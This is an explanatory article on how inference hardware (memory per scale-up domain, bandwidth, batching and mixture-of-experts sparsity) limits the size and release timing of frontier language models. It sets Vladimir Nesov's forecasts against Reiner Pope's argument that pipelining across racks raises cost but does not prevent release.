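# How inference hardware shapes when and how frontier AI models are released

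## How large models are served and why memory is pooled

Inference is the work of running a trained AI model to answer requests. A company trains a large language model, such as Claude or Gemini, over weeks or months. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its output. After release, the company runs the model for every user request. Small models can run on a laptop, but the largest do not fit on any single chip, so companies spread them over many. The speed at which those chips exchange data then determines much of the service's cost and response time.

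Before a million people can use a newly trained model of several trillion parameters, its developer must own or rent the hardware to run it. Few manufacturers make the hardware best suited to the job, and few companies own much of it. Some observers conclude that chip schedules, or the owners of the chips, determine when the most capable models are released. Others reply that less suitable hardware makes a release slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Both views start from the same calculations of memory and speed.

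### What has to sit in memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces an answer one token at a time: it computes a token, adds it to the text so far and starts on the next. Engineers call this stage decode. (Reading the user's prompt, which comes first, puts less strain on memory, because the chips can process all of the prompt's tokens together.)

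During decode, the chips need the model's weights, or stored parameters, and all users share one copy. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a trillion parameters take a terabyte (TB), or half that at 4 bits.

The chips must also hold the KV cache, the stored working data for each conversation. The model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, and the cache saves the chips from reprocessing them every time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache for DeepSeek-V3, a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes up 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes (GB). The same conversation would take up 52 GB on Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

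Designers keep shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed for a million-token conversation, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The weights, however, now take up more memory, mostly because of a design called mixture of experts (MoE). In an MoE model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model's total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are the much smaller share it uses for any one token. The model's sparsity is its total parameters divided by its active parameters.

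DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, a sparsity of about 18. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, a sparsity of about 33, and stores its expert weights at 4 bits. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion total and 49 billion active, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Kimi K3, from Moonshot, another Chinese company, was the largest model with downloadable weights in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models.

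### Domains and networks

An AI chip keeps weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged right beside the processor. NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip has 80 GB. A model that needs more memory than that must be split across several chips, which then exchange results many times for every token. Manufacturers therefore sell chips in groups with very fast links between them. The chips in such a group, called a scale-up domain (or "scale-up world" on forums), can work as one machine on a single step of a model. An H100 server is a domain of eight chips. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, meaning its domain of 72 chips fills a whole rack.

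Data travel between domains over the scale-out network, the slower wiring that runs across the data centre. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a blackboard lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Reiner Pope (2026) gives the rule of thumb that this network has roughly an eighth of the bandwidth available within a domain. Pope runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips. Manufacturers' figures show a gap at least that wide. Each NVIDIA H100 has 900 GB per second of bandwidth to the other chips in its server, while the whole server has 800 GB per second of networking, or 100 GB per second per chip. In the GB200 rack the gap is 18 to 1, according to figures in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

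The weights of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 5 TB. An eight-chip H100 server has 0.64 TB of memory, so the weights nearly fill eight servers and leave almost no room for the KV caches for users' conversations. One GB200 rack has 13.4 TB, which leaves 8.4 TB for KV caches.

The table below makes the same comparison for the main systems in use. The figures come from the makers' specifications: NVIDIA's for the GB200 rack and the GB300, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* for Amazon's Trainium 2, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* for Google's chip.

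| Scale-up domain | Chips | Memory (TB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Domains needed to hold 5 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 27 | 8 |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 | 38 | 5 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.4 | 576 | 1 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 20 | 576 | 1 |
| Trainium 2 UltraServer | 64 | 6.6 | 185 | 1 |
| Ironwood, 256 chips | 256 | 53 | 1,890 | 1 |

AWS advertises the Trainium system as having 6 TB of memory. Its technical documentation lists 6,144 gibibytes, which is 6.6 TB because a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte. The figures in the Ironwood row are Google's single-chip figures multiplied by 256.

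The domains in the table also differ in how their chips are connected. In an NVIDIA rack, switches connect every chip to every other. AWS builds its UltraServer from four smaller machines, and the links between those machines run at a quarter of the speed of the links inside them. An Ironwood chip has direct links only to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so a message to a distant chip passes through others on the way. In return, the grid can grow very large, and Google Cloud offers Ironwood as a single scale-up pod of either 256 or 9,216 chips. Amazon has also moved to a larger domain with its Trainium 3 UltraServer, which joins up to 144 chips with 144 GB of memory each, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, or about 21 TB in total.

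### The two limits on a decode step

A model must first fit in memory, but its speed also matters. Pope's lecture uses two equations to explain much of what determines how fast a model can run once it fits.

In one decode step the chips produce one new token for each conversation in a batch, the set of conversations that they process together. They have to multiply every one of those tokens by the model's active parameters. They also have to read the weights out of HBM, along with each conversation's KV cache. The multiplying and the reading overlap, so the step lasts at least as long as the slower of the two:

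> compute time = 2 × batch size × active parameters ÷ operations per second

> memory time = (size of weights + batch size × KV cache per conversation) ÷ memory bandwidth

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Pope leaves it out, counting only multiplications, but Erdil (2025) includes it in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Both equations give lower bounds because they omit some of the arithmetic and all of the delay in the links between chips.

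Compute time depends on active parameters, but memory time depends on the total. Different tokens in a large batch go to different experts, and between them they need nearly all of the experts, so the chips have to read nearly all of the weights. (With only a handful of conversations the chips could skip the unused experts, and the second equation then overstates the reading.)

With the sparsity of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 10-trillion-parameter model would have about 300 billion active parameters. A GB200 rack reads memory at 576 TB per second, so it would take 8.7 milliseconds to read the model's 5 TB of weights, and no batch size would make a step faster than that. An H100 server reads 27 TB per second, so it would take 185 milliseconds even if the weights fit in its memory, and each user would get about five tokens per second. Pooling memory therefore increases speed as well as capacity. The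 chips in a domain each read their own share of the weights at the same time, so a domain with more chips finishes sooner.

If the operator fills the rest of the rack's memory with conversations, each step has to read all 13.4 TB. This takes 23 milliseconds, so each user receives about 43 tokens per second. Pope derives a common step length of about 20 milliseconds in the same way, by dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth. An operator gains little by letting a step run longer, because a step never needs to read anything in memory twice.

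### What a larger batch saves

The operator pays the same hourly price for the rack however many conversations it serves. Reading the weights takes the same time for one conversation as for ten thousand, while each added conversation increases the size of the caches and the number of multiplications. A larger batch therefore lowers the cost per token of reading the weights but doesn't change the other costs per token.

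The rack from the example shows how much batching lowers the price of tokens. The calculation assumes rent of $2 per chip per hour, Pope's round figure, or $144 an hour for the rack. It also assumes that each conversation is 12,000 tokens long and that the cache per token is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. With 100 conversations in the batch, a step takes 8.8 milliseconds and a million tokens cost $3.53. With 1,000, a step takes 10.1 milliseconds and the price falls to 41 cents. With 10,000, which fills the memory, a step takes 23 milliseconds and the price falls to 9 cents. Real costs are higher because chips rarely reach their rated speed, but most of the fortyfold drop in price comes from batching alone.

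The same trade-off appears in what AI companies sell. Patel said several offer a "fast mode" that streams tokens at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, which Pope attributed mainly to smaller batches. The example gives roughly similar figures: cutting the batch from 10,000 to 1,000 makes each user's answer 2.3 times faster and 4.4 times more expensive. A very cheap "slow mode" would be harder to offer, because almost all the remaining cost in a large batch comes from caches and multiplications, and waiting to add more users does not spread that cost.

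How large should the batch be? Leave the KV cache aside for a moment and look for the point at which the multiplying takes exactly as long as the reading of the weights. Setting the two times equal and solving for the batch gives:

> batch size = (operations per second × bytes per parameter) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

The last bracket is the model's sparsity, and everything before it depends on the hardware and the number format. For the GB200 rack, NVIDIA lists 720 million billion operations per second at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. With 576 TB per second of bandwidth, the terms before the last bracket come to 312. This gives Pope's rule that an efficient batch is about 300 times the sparsity, whatever the size of the model.

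Pope says that the ratio of 300 has held fairly steady from one generation of chips to the next, but it is higher on the newest rack in the table. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists each GB300 chip at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 TB per second of bandwidth, which puts the ratio nearer 470. Operators of that rack therefore need batches about 1.5 times as large to keep the processors busy.

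Erdil explains why the balance point is the right batch size for a model without experts. When conversations are short, a smaller batch raises the cost per token without speeding up answers, because the chips still have to read all the weights. A larger batch makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token. Once the caches are large, as in the example, a smaller batch does speed up answers, and the efficient batch size is larger than the rule gives. Pope advises doubling or tripling the figure in any case, because real chips fall short of their specifications.

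Sparsity affects the rule because the router divides the batch among the experts. *MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads*, a blog post on serving research from ByteDance, gives an example using the A100, an older NVIDIA chip. For a model without experts, the chip's balance point is a batch of 156. Mixtral 8x22B sends each token to two of its eight experts, so at that batch size each expert receives only 39 tokens, and the expert layers run at a quarter of the chip's peak speed. The operator needs a batch four times as large to reach full speed.

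Zhao and colleagues, who built DeepSeek's model, report that each token uses eight chosen experts plus one that every token uses. Pope's lecture incorrectly assumes 32 of the 256 experts, which gives a sparsity of 8 and a batch of 2,400. Calculated from total and active parameters, the sparsity is 18 and the batch is about 5,400. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the batch is nearly 10,000.

Filling batches of that size takes a lot of traffic. Pope estimates that a batch of 2,000, at about 64 steps a second, yields 128,000 tokens per second, about a thousandth of what Google's Gemini models were producing worldwide. With the corrected sparsity, DeepSeek-V3 would need closer to 350,000 tokens per second. A company with less traffic can still serve the model but pays more per token. Users don't wait long, because a new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds and a request that just misses one gets its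 first token within about 40 milliseconds.

Companies accept these demands because sparsity saves computing. Pope cites an older scaling study in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model without experts. The sparse model did less than a third of the multiplications per token but had to store far more parameters. Storing them takes a great deal of fast memory, but Pope regards the trade as a clear gain in speed and cost for a company with plenty of users.

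### Traffic between experts

Operators usually lay out an MoE model using expert parallelism, placing different experts of one layer on different chips. Pope's example puts 256 experts on 64 of the rack's 72 chips, four to a chip. At every layer, each token's data travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Since the router may pick any expert for any token, any chip may have to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all traffic.

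Zhao and colleagues calculated how long this traffic takes, assuming one expert per chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Each token's data, about 7,000 numbers, goes to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two bytes per number. Over InfiniBand, a common scale-out network, at 50 GB per second, one exchange for all 32 tokens takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each layer needs two exchanges because the chips alternate between two half-batches, so the total is 14.76 milliseconds per token. That limits the speed to 67 tokens per second. At the 900 GB per second available inside a GB200 rack, the total drops to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

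Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is an ideal. One expert per chip would take more chips than the rack has, and reading DeepSeek-V3's weights from the rack's memory would by itself take over a millisecond. The first figure, 67 tokens per second, is still fast enough to offer the model, since it is far faster than anyone reads. Speed matters more for models that reason at length before they answer. The comparison does show where the time goes, and *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) agrees. It found that the bottlenecks of mixture-of-experts models are the bandwidth between chips and uneven load, where too many tokens go to the same expert and the other chips have to wait for it.

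When one layer is spread over two racks, every exchange uses the slow network between them. On average, half of the tokens' data has to leave the rack, and the whole step has to wait for that half. Pope concludes that the size of a rack limits the size of an expert layer. An operator can instead put different layers on different racks, so that a token's data crosses the slow network only when it moves from one rack to the next. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism, and much of the disagreement over release dates is about how well it works.

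Much depends on the links between chips. Twenty-one H100 servers have the same 13.4 TB of memory as one GB200 rack, and almost the same total memory bandwidth, 567 TB per second against 576. They also have more chips, 168 to the rack's 72. But the servers form 21 separate domains, and all traffic between domains goes over the scale-out network.

If one in twenty of the company's million users is waiting for output at any moment, the company has 50,000 conversations to serve at once. At 10,000 conversations per rack, the 10-trillion-parameter model needs five GB200 racks, or 360 chips. Prompts, busy hours and spare capacity would multiply that number several times, but it would still be modest. By comparison, Mistral trained its much smaller Large 4 on 4,000 chips of the same family, according to Franzen. Conversation length affects the number of racks more than anything else. At 120,000 tokens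 per conversation instead of 12,000, only about 1,000 conversations fit on a rack beside the weights, and the same users need fifty racks.

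## The view that hardware schedules set model size and release dates

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in detail in 2025 and 2026 that chip schedules govern the size of frontier models. In his account, each generation of hardware limits how large a model a company can serve to a mass audience at a comfortable speed. A developer that could train a larger model must wait until enough of the next generation is running, release a smaller model in the meantime, or accept slow and expensive service. If so, anyone who knows NVIDIA's roadmap and the pace of data-centre construction could estimate how large the best public models will be in a given year.

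Nesov expects operators to use pipeline parallelism to run a model across several scale-up domains. Each domain in the pipeline lengthens the wait for each token, and in his view this delay limits model size.

### From reading speed to a ceiling on size

The derivation starts with T, the time a domain takes to read all of its HBM once, which Pope put at about 20 milliseconds. Nesov uses 20 milliseconds for the H100 and 24 for the GB200. The GB300 takes 36 because it has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth. Rubin, the next generation, takes 13 because its newer memory moves data almost three times as fast.

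The makers' specifications largely agree, giving 23 milliseconds for a GB200 rack and 35 for a GB300 rack. They give 24 milliseconds for the H100 instead of 20, but this does not change the result below.

Nesov then sets a target speed of 80 tokens per second for each user. If each pass through the model produced one token, a pass could last only 12.5 milliseconds. Multi-token prediction allows longer passes, because a small extra component predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them in a single pass. Nesov assumes that this yields three tokens per pass on average, so a pass can last 37.5 milliseconds. He also assumes that the weights fill half of the memory and the users' KV caches fill the other half.

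Suppose that the model's layers are spread over a pipeline of N domains. To keep every domain busy, the operator divides the conversations into N groups, so that each domain works on a different group at any moment. A domain stores the caches of all N groups for its own layers, but it reads only those of the group it is working on. Its share of a pass therefore takes T/2 for the weights and T/2N for the caches. Over the whole pipeline this comes to:

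> time per pass = N × T/2 + T/2 = (N + 1) × T/2

This must be at most 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can be at most 75 ÷ T.

For the GB200, 75 ÷ 24 is 3.1, which allows a pipeline of two racks. Together they have about 27 TB of memory, and the half used for weights holds about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. A third rack would lengthen each pass to 48 milliseconds and cut the speed to about 62 tokens per second. For the H100, 75 ÷ 20 is 3.75, which allows two servers. Half of their combined 1.28 TB holds 1.3 trillion parameters. By this reckoning, the move from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks raised the maximum model size about twentyfold.

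Buying more of the old hardware lets a company serve more users, but not a larger model at the same speed, because domains in a pipeline work on each token one after another. The time to read all the weights is therefore their total size divided by the bandwidth of a single domain, however many domains there are. In 37.5 milliseconds, an H100 server can read about 1 TB, or 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits, which leaves no time to read the caches.

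An operator could avoid this limit by spreading each layer's experts over many domains, which would then read their shares at the same time. Nesov rules this out by assumption. He acknowledges that DeepSeek designed V3 to be served across domains, but he doubts that the largest models could use the same design, because the network delays at every layer would add up. Much of the case against his view depends on whether he is right about this.

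Nesov's other assumptions also affect the ceilings. If each pass yields two tokens instead of three, each pass can last only 25 milliseconds, which shortens the GB200 pipeline to one rack and lowers its ceiling to about 13 trillion parameters. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 4 halves each ceiling. Nesov regards all the ceilings as optimistic because they leave out arithmetic and network delays, and he thinks users would in practice get closer to 60 tokens per second than 80.

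The formula allows only one GB300 rack, with 20 trillion parameters, which is less than the older GB200 gets. This result comes purely from the way he splits the memory. An operator could leave a third of a GB300 rack's memory empty and run it like a GB200 rack, so the newer rack's true ceiling can't be lower.

### The sizes that training calls for

A ceiling on model size matters only if developers want to build larger models. Nesov estimates the size they want from the amount of computing used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text, so a developer with a fixed number of operations can choose between a larger model and more text. Experiments on smaller models suggest the best balance.

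From Meta's report on Llama 3, Nesov takes a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for a model without experts. Sparse models do best with more text, so he triples the ratio to 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8 and raises it sixfold, to 240, at a sparsity of 30. The budget then fixes the size:

> active parameters = √(operations ÷ (6 × tokens per active parameter))

For 2026 he assumed a budget of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly what 200,000 H100s perform in three months at 40% of their rated speed. The formula gives 1.3 trillion active parameters, or about 10 trillion in total at a sparsity of 8.

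In Nesov's estimates, training text also runs short from 2027. He assumes developers have about 200 trillion distinct tokens and make up for the shortage partly by reusing text and partly by enlarging the model. The table below compares his estimated model sizes with his ceilings, in trillions of total parameters. Rubin Ultra is a version of Rubin that NVIDIA plans to sell in racks of 144 larger chips. Feynman is the generation after that, and Nesov guesses that eight Feynman racks will form one domain.

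| Year | Hardware | Domains in pipeline | Largest servable model | Training operations | Size that training calls for | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1 | 1.1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 8 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 2 | 27 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 | 8 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 1 | 20 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 8 |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 4 | 83 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 | 8 |
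| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 4 | 442 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 | 30 |
| 2029 | Feynman, first year | 3 | 1,700 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 650 | 30 |
| 2030 | Feynman, second year | 4 | 2,900 | 10²⁹ | 790 | 30 |

Nesov concludes that 2024 was the most constrained year. Training budgets justified a model of 4.2 trillion parameters, but a pair of H100 servers could serve only about 1.3 trillion. Developers had to build much smaller models or accept slow, expensive service.

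By his own figures, serving hardware limits model size for only part of the decade. In 2025 and 2026, the models fit if developers accept a sparsity of 8. In 2027, a sparsity of 30 is still not possible, because it would take 96 trillion parameters and the hardware ceiling is 83 trillion. From 2028, if the larger racks arrive on time, even models that sparse fit easily, and pretraining compute limits their size instead.

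### Why developers would fill the available memory

Nesov treats the ceilings as rough forecasts of model size for the years when they are below the size that training calls for. Most of the cost of a token comes from active parameters and the KV cache, so a developer can add total parameters at little extra cost until the weights make it hard to stay within the time limit. The extra parameters also improve the model. Nesov interprets one scaling study as showing that a model with a sparsity of 8 matches a model without experts trained on three times as much compute, and that a sparsity of 30 matches six times as much. He therefore sees little reason to keep the largest models much smaller than the hardware allows.

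He also checked whether customers could afford such models. By his estimate, the 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 would cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $46 per million output tokens to serve. Prices of $14 and $70 would leave a gross margin of 70%. The result depends heavily on how people use the model. He assumes that 98% of tokens are input and that the system has already processed and stored most of that input. He also assumes long-term rental prices for chips that don't yet exist.

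Models with public weights offer some support for this view. Nesov points out that Chinese developers have generally aimed for about a trillion parameters, close to what eight-chip servers can handle. But he also attributes their models' high sparsity to a shortage of computing power, which keeps these companies from training or serving models with more active parameters. It is therefore impossible to tell from model size alone which limit mattered more.

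Serving hardware also affects how good a large model becomes. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long answers and training rewards the good ones. Writing those answers is decode, so it has the same speed and memory limits as serving. A developer that trains an oversized model early may therefore find it slow to improve as well as slow to serve. According to Nesov, such a developer could finish pretraining well before it had a product worth releasing.

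### Two years from the roadmap to mass service

The years in the table assume that companies have installed enough of a system about a year after its release. In comments from late 2025, Nesov described a longer wait. Cloud companies first offer a new system to customers six to nine months after the first deliveries. An AI company then waits another 12 to 18 months to have enough of it to serve a large user base. Meanwhile, the company uses its few new machines for smaller models designed for the old system, or trains a larger model that it can barely deploy.

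Nesov's main example is the GB200 rack. NVIDIA's roadmap listed it for release in 2024, but cloud companies began to announce meaningful access around spring 2025. In late 2025 the best-known sites were the 200-megawatt first phase of OpenAI's campus in Abilene and Microsoft's 300-megawatt data centres. SemiAnalysis had estimated that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts for inference alone in September 2025. Nesov inferred that OpenAI had sized GPT-5 for the older eight-chip servers, and that the racks would support larger flagship models only in 2026, two years after their nominal release.

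Nesov attributed the lag to the limited output of factories and construction crews. Another commenter asked why operators couldn't put new chips and more memory into a proven rack. Nesov replied that redesign was irrelevant because even when a system works on the first day, manufacturers need months, and sometimes two years, to produce all the parts and assemble them in finished buildings. The first fifth of the machines is ready long before the rest, so customers can rent a new system well before any company has enough machines to serve a flagship model on it to everyone.

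Sales figures fit this timing. Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold to date. At 140 to 160 kilowatts each, they would draw about 7 gigawatts, or five times the power SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI needed for inference in 2025. The racks are split among many buyers, some are used for training, and some may not be running yet. Still, the total makes it plausible that several companies could serve models sized for a whole rack in 2026.

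The longer lag changes how to read the table for 2025. If GB200 racks were too scarce that year, developers depended on eight-chip servers, the newest of which used B200 chips and had about 1.5 TB of memory. The formula allows a model to use two of these servers, which limits it to about 3 trillion parameters, less than the 7.2 trillion that training called for. Nesov calculates that a 7.2-trillion-parameter model would need five of these servers and run at no more than 44 tokens per second, and he suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have been such a model. The squeeze of 2024 therefore probably lasted through most of 2025.

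Nesov's forecasts have also changed. In an earlier comment, he expected that NVIDIA's customers would not be able to serve a 30-trillion-parameter model efficiently until about 2029, or late 2028 at the earliest. His later derivation allows 83 trillion parameters in 2027, mainly because it accounts for Rubin's faster memory, which makes longer pipelines practical. This shift of about two years suggests that the argument is more useful for explaining why large models are hard to deploy than for predicting when a particular one will come out. NVIDIA's roadmap is also uncertain, since SemiAnalysis has reported a delay to the Rubin Ultra rack.

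Companies also face different dates. Google's Ironwood chips come in domains with far more memory than an NVIDIA rack, and Anthropic has arranged to use large numbers of them. In the same earlier comment, Nesov expected Google and Anthropic to serve models of 30 trillion parameters from late 2026 or early 2027, well ahead of any rival that relied on NVIDIA.

### How much computing the models really took

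All the model sizes calculated from training needs depend on outsiders' guesses about training budgets. In December 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gave some information about its own training budgets. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts how well successive Anthropic models predicted text after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a similar chart and proposed that companies use the measure to pace their progress.

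According to a statement released with the chart, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN noted a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining took even fewer operations.

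Nesov had assumed a budget of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a frontier model of 2026. At 10²⁶ operations, a thirteenth of that budget, his formula gives a model about 3.6 times smaller, because size grows with the square root of the budget. This model would have 0.37 trillion active parameters and, at a sparsity of 8, 3 trillion in total. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.5 TB, or about a ninth of the memory in a GB200 rack. Even at a sparsity of 30, the total would be only about 8 trillion parameters, far below the ceilings of 20 to 27 trillion for current racks.

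A 3-trillion-parameter model is still more than twice the maximum size for a pair of H100 servers. The move from servers to racks therefore mattered a great deal for a model of this size, but a developer with enough GB200 racks would not need to wait for Rubin or later hardware. The claim that hardware limited model size in 2024 is more robust. Nesov's estimate of that year's training budget would have to be about ten times too high for the model size it implies to fall from 4.2 trillion parameters to 1.3 trillion. An error that large is possible, since his assumption for 2026 was 13 times the figure for most Claude models, but those were not necessarily the largest models of their time.

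The word "most" leaves out the largest models, which are the ones the argument is about. Replying to backslashN, Nesov wrote that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He nevertheless lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 series from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. By his formula, training a model of that size takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, down from his earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶.

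Nesov's revised estimate cuts the training operations by a factor of four but the model's size by less than a third. He now assumes that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips perform half as many operations as in 8-bit. He also halves the best ratio of text to active parameters, from 120 to 60, which makes the model larger for a given number of operations. These two changes cancel in the formula, so the model shrinks only because he cuts the training hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. This combination is a guess, which he chose partly because it also agrees with outside estimates of Anthropic's profit margins.

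The ratio of text to parameters was already in dispute. One commenter on Nesov's forecasts recommended a newer scaling law called Farseer, under which the best ratio rises as compute budgets grow. Developers with large budgets would then train smaller models on more text, and the hardware would constrain them less. Nesov objected that Farseer extrapolates from experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, several hundred thousand times smaller than a frontier training run. The commenter replied that the older law, Chinchilla, fits those experiments well on average but errs in a consistent pattern, which suggests that the law has the wrong form.

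But the commenter had also expected frontier models to be sparser than Nesov assumed, and therefore larger in total. Nesov argued that very sparse models need more text, which is already scarce for the largest training runs. The commenter became more open to lower sparsity for models from those runs, but pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much text they have.

The table below applies Nesov's formula to the old and new assumptions, with sizes in trillions of parameters. The last column doubles the ratio of text to active parameters, as he does for a sparsity of 30. He uses the budget of 3 × 10²⁶ as an illustration for Fable.

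| Model | Training operations | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters at sparsity 8 | Total at sparsity 8 | Total at sparsity 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, original assumption | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 120 | 1.3 | 10 | 29 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models | 10²⁶ | 120 | 0.37 | 3 | 8 |
| Same limit, revised ratio | 10²⁶ | 60 | 0.53 | 4 | 11 |
| Largest Claude model, illustration | 3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 0.9 | 7 | 19 |
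| 2027, revised assumption | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 60 | 2.0 | 16 | 43 |

At a sparsity of 8, every model in the table fits under the ceilings for current racks, including the 2027 model. Nesov originally expected that model to have 30 trillion parameters, too many for a pair of GB200 racks. With the revised budget, its developer could release it without waiting for Rubin. The developer would need the newer racks only if it wanted a sparsity of 30, a gain Nesov equates with roughly doubling the training compute.

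The date of that release may depend on a deliberate delay rather than on chips. Nesov thinks Anthropic's next larger model will come from a pretraining run that the company has postponed until January 2027, as one of its voluntary steps to slow AI development.

Model size is also only one source of capability. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If algorithms contribute as much at other companies, a developer whose hardware limits it to a few trillion parameters can keep releasing more capable models of the same size.

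## The view that small domains raise cost but do not prevent release

A developer whose model is too big for one domain can spread it over several and accept slower or more expensive service. Reiner Pope worked through this option after the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory. Patel noted that GPT-4 reportedly had over a trillion parameters in 2023, and that much larger models had begun to appear only in the previous six months. Pope agreed that larger domains had helped a great deal but concluded that memory capacity had not been the limit on model size.

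His argument depends on pipeline parallelism, in which each domain, or stage, holds some of the model's layers.

### Light traffic between stages

A token's data cross the slow network only once per stage, but they go to several experts and back in every layer. Pope compares the time that the two kinds of traffic take:

> time on links inside the domain ÷ time on the network between domains = 2 × experts per token × layers per stage ÷ 8

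The 2 stands for the trip to the experts and back, and the 8 for the faster links inside the domain. If the result is at least 1, the slow network is not the bottleneck. With eight experts per token, the result is 2 even when a rack holds only one layer.

Bandwidth inside a GB200 rack is 18 times the bandwidth between racks. With two layers per rack, traffic between racks would take less time than traffic inside them, while one layer would fall just short. If DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers were split across four racks, each rack would hold about 15, and traffic between racks would take about a thirteenth as long as traffic inside them.

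### Why the caches do not shrink

Adding stages reduces the weights that each chip has to store. It does not do the same for the KV cache. Pope starts from the memory that each chip needs:

> memory per chip = (size of weights + conversations × cache per conversation) ÷ (chips per domain × domains)

As in Nesov's calculation, the operator needs one batch in circulation for each domain to keep them all busy. The number of conversations is therefore the batch size times the number of domains, which gives:

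> memory per chip = size of weights ÷ (chips per domain × domains) + batch size × cache per conversation ÷ chips per domain

The number of domains cancels out of the last term. Each chip stores the cache for fewer layers, but for proportionally more conversations.

The table below applies the formula to the 10-trillion-parameter model on GB200 racks, with 10,000 conversations of 12,000 tokens in each batch. Each chip has 186 GB of memory.

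| Racks in pipeline | Conversations in circulation | Weights per chip (GB) | KV cache per chip (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 69 | 117 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 35 | 117 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 17 | 117 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 9 | 117 |

Most of the memory saving comes from adding the second rack. Even with eight racks, the freed memory would allow conversations only about 1.5 times as long. Pipelining therefore makes room for larger models but does little to allow longer conversations.

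Pipelining also makes the engineering harder. Pope called it "a massive hassle", and Patel noted that some model designs, such as Kimi's, let a layer use the output of layers several steps back, which may sit on another rack. In training, pipelining also leaves chips idle when the whole pipeline switches from computing outputs to computing corrections. Serving doesn't have this idle time because it only computes outputs, so one batch can directly follow another.

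### The delay at each hop

Four racks that each read a quarter of the weights, one after another, take as long as one rack reading all of them. The only added delay comes from the hops between racks, where data pass through a network card and one or more switches. Pope guessed that a hop takes a few milliseconds but said he could be wrong by a factor of ten. Patel worked out that four stages might add 10 milliseconds per token, which would lengthen a 20-millisecond step to 30 and cut the speed by a third.

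Published measurements suggest a much shorter delay. Zhao and colleagues found that a tiny message takes 3.7 microseconds to cross an InfiniBand network with several switches, and 3.3 microseconds over NVIDIA's links inside a server. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured about 33 microseconds on a cluster of two servers. The delay was the same within a server as between servers, so Liu attributed it to the communication software rather than the wires.

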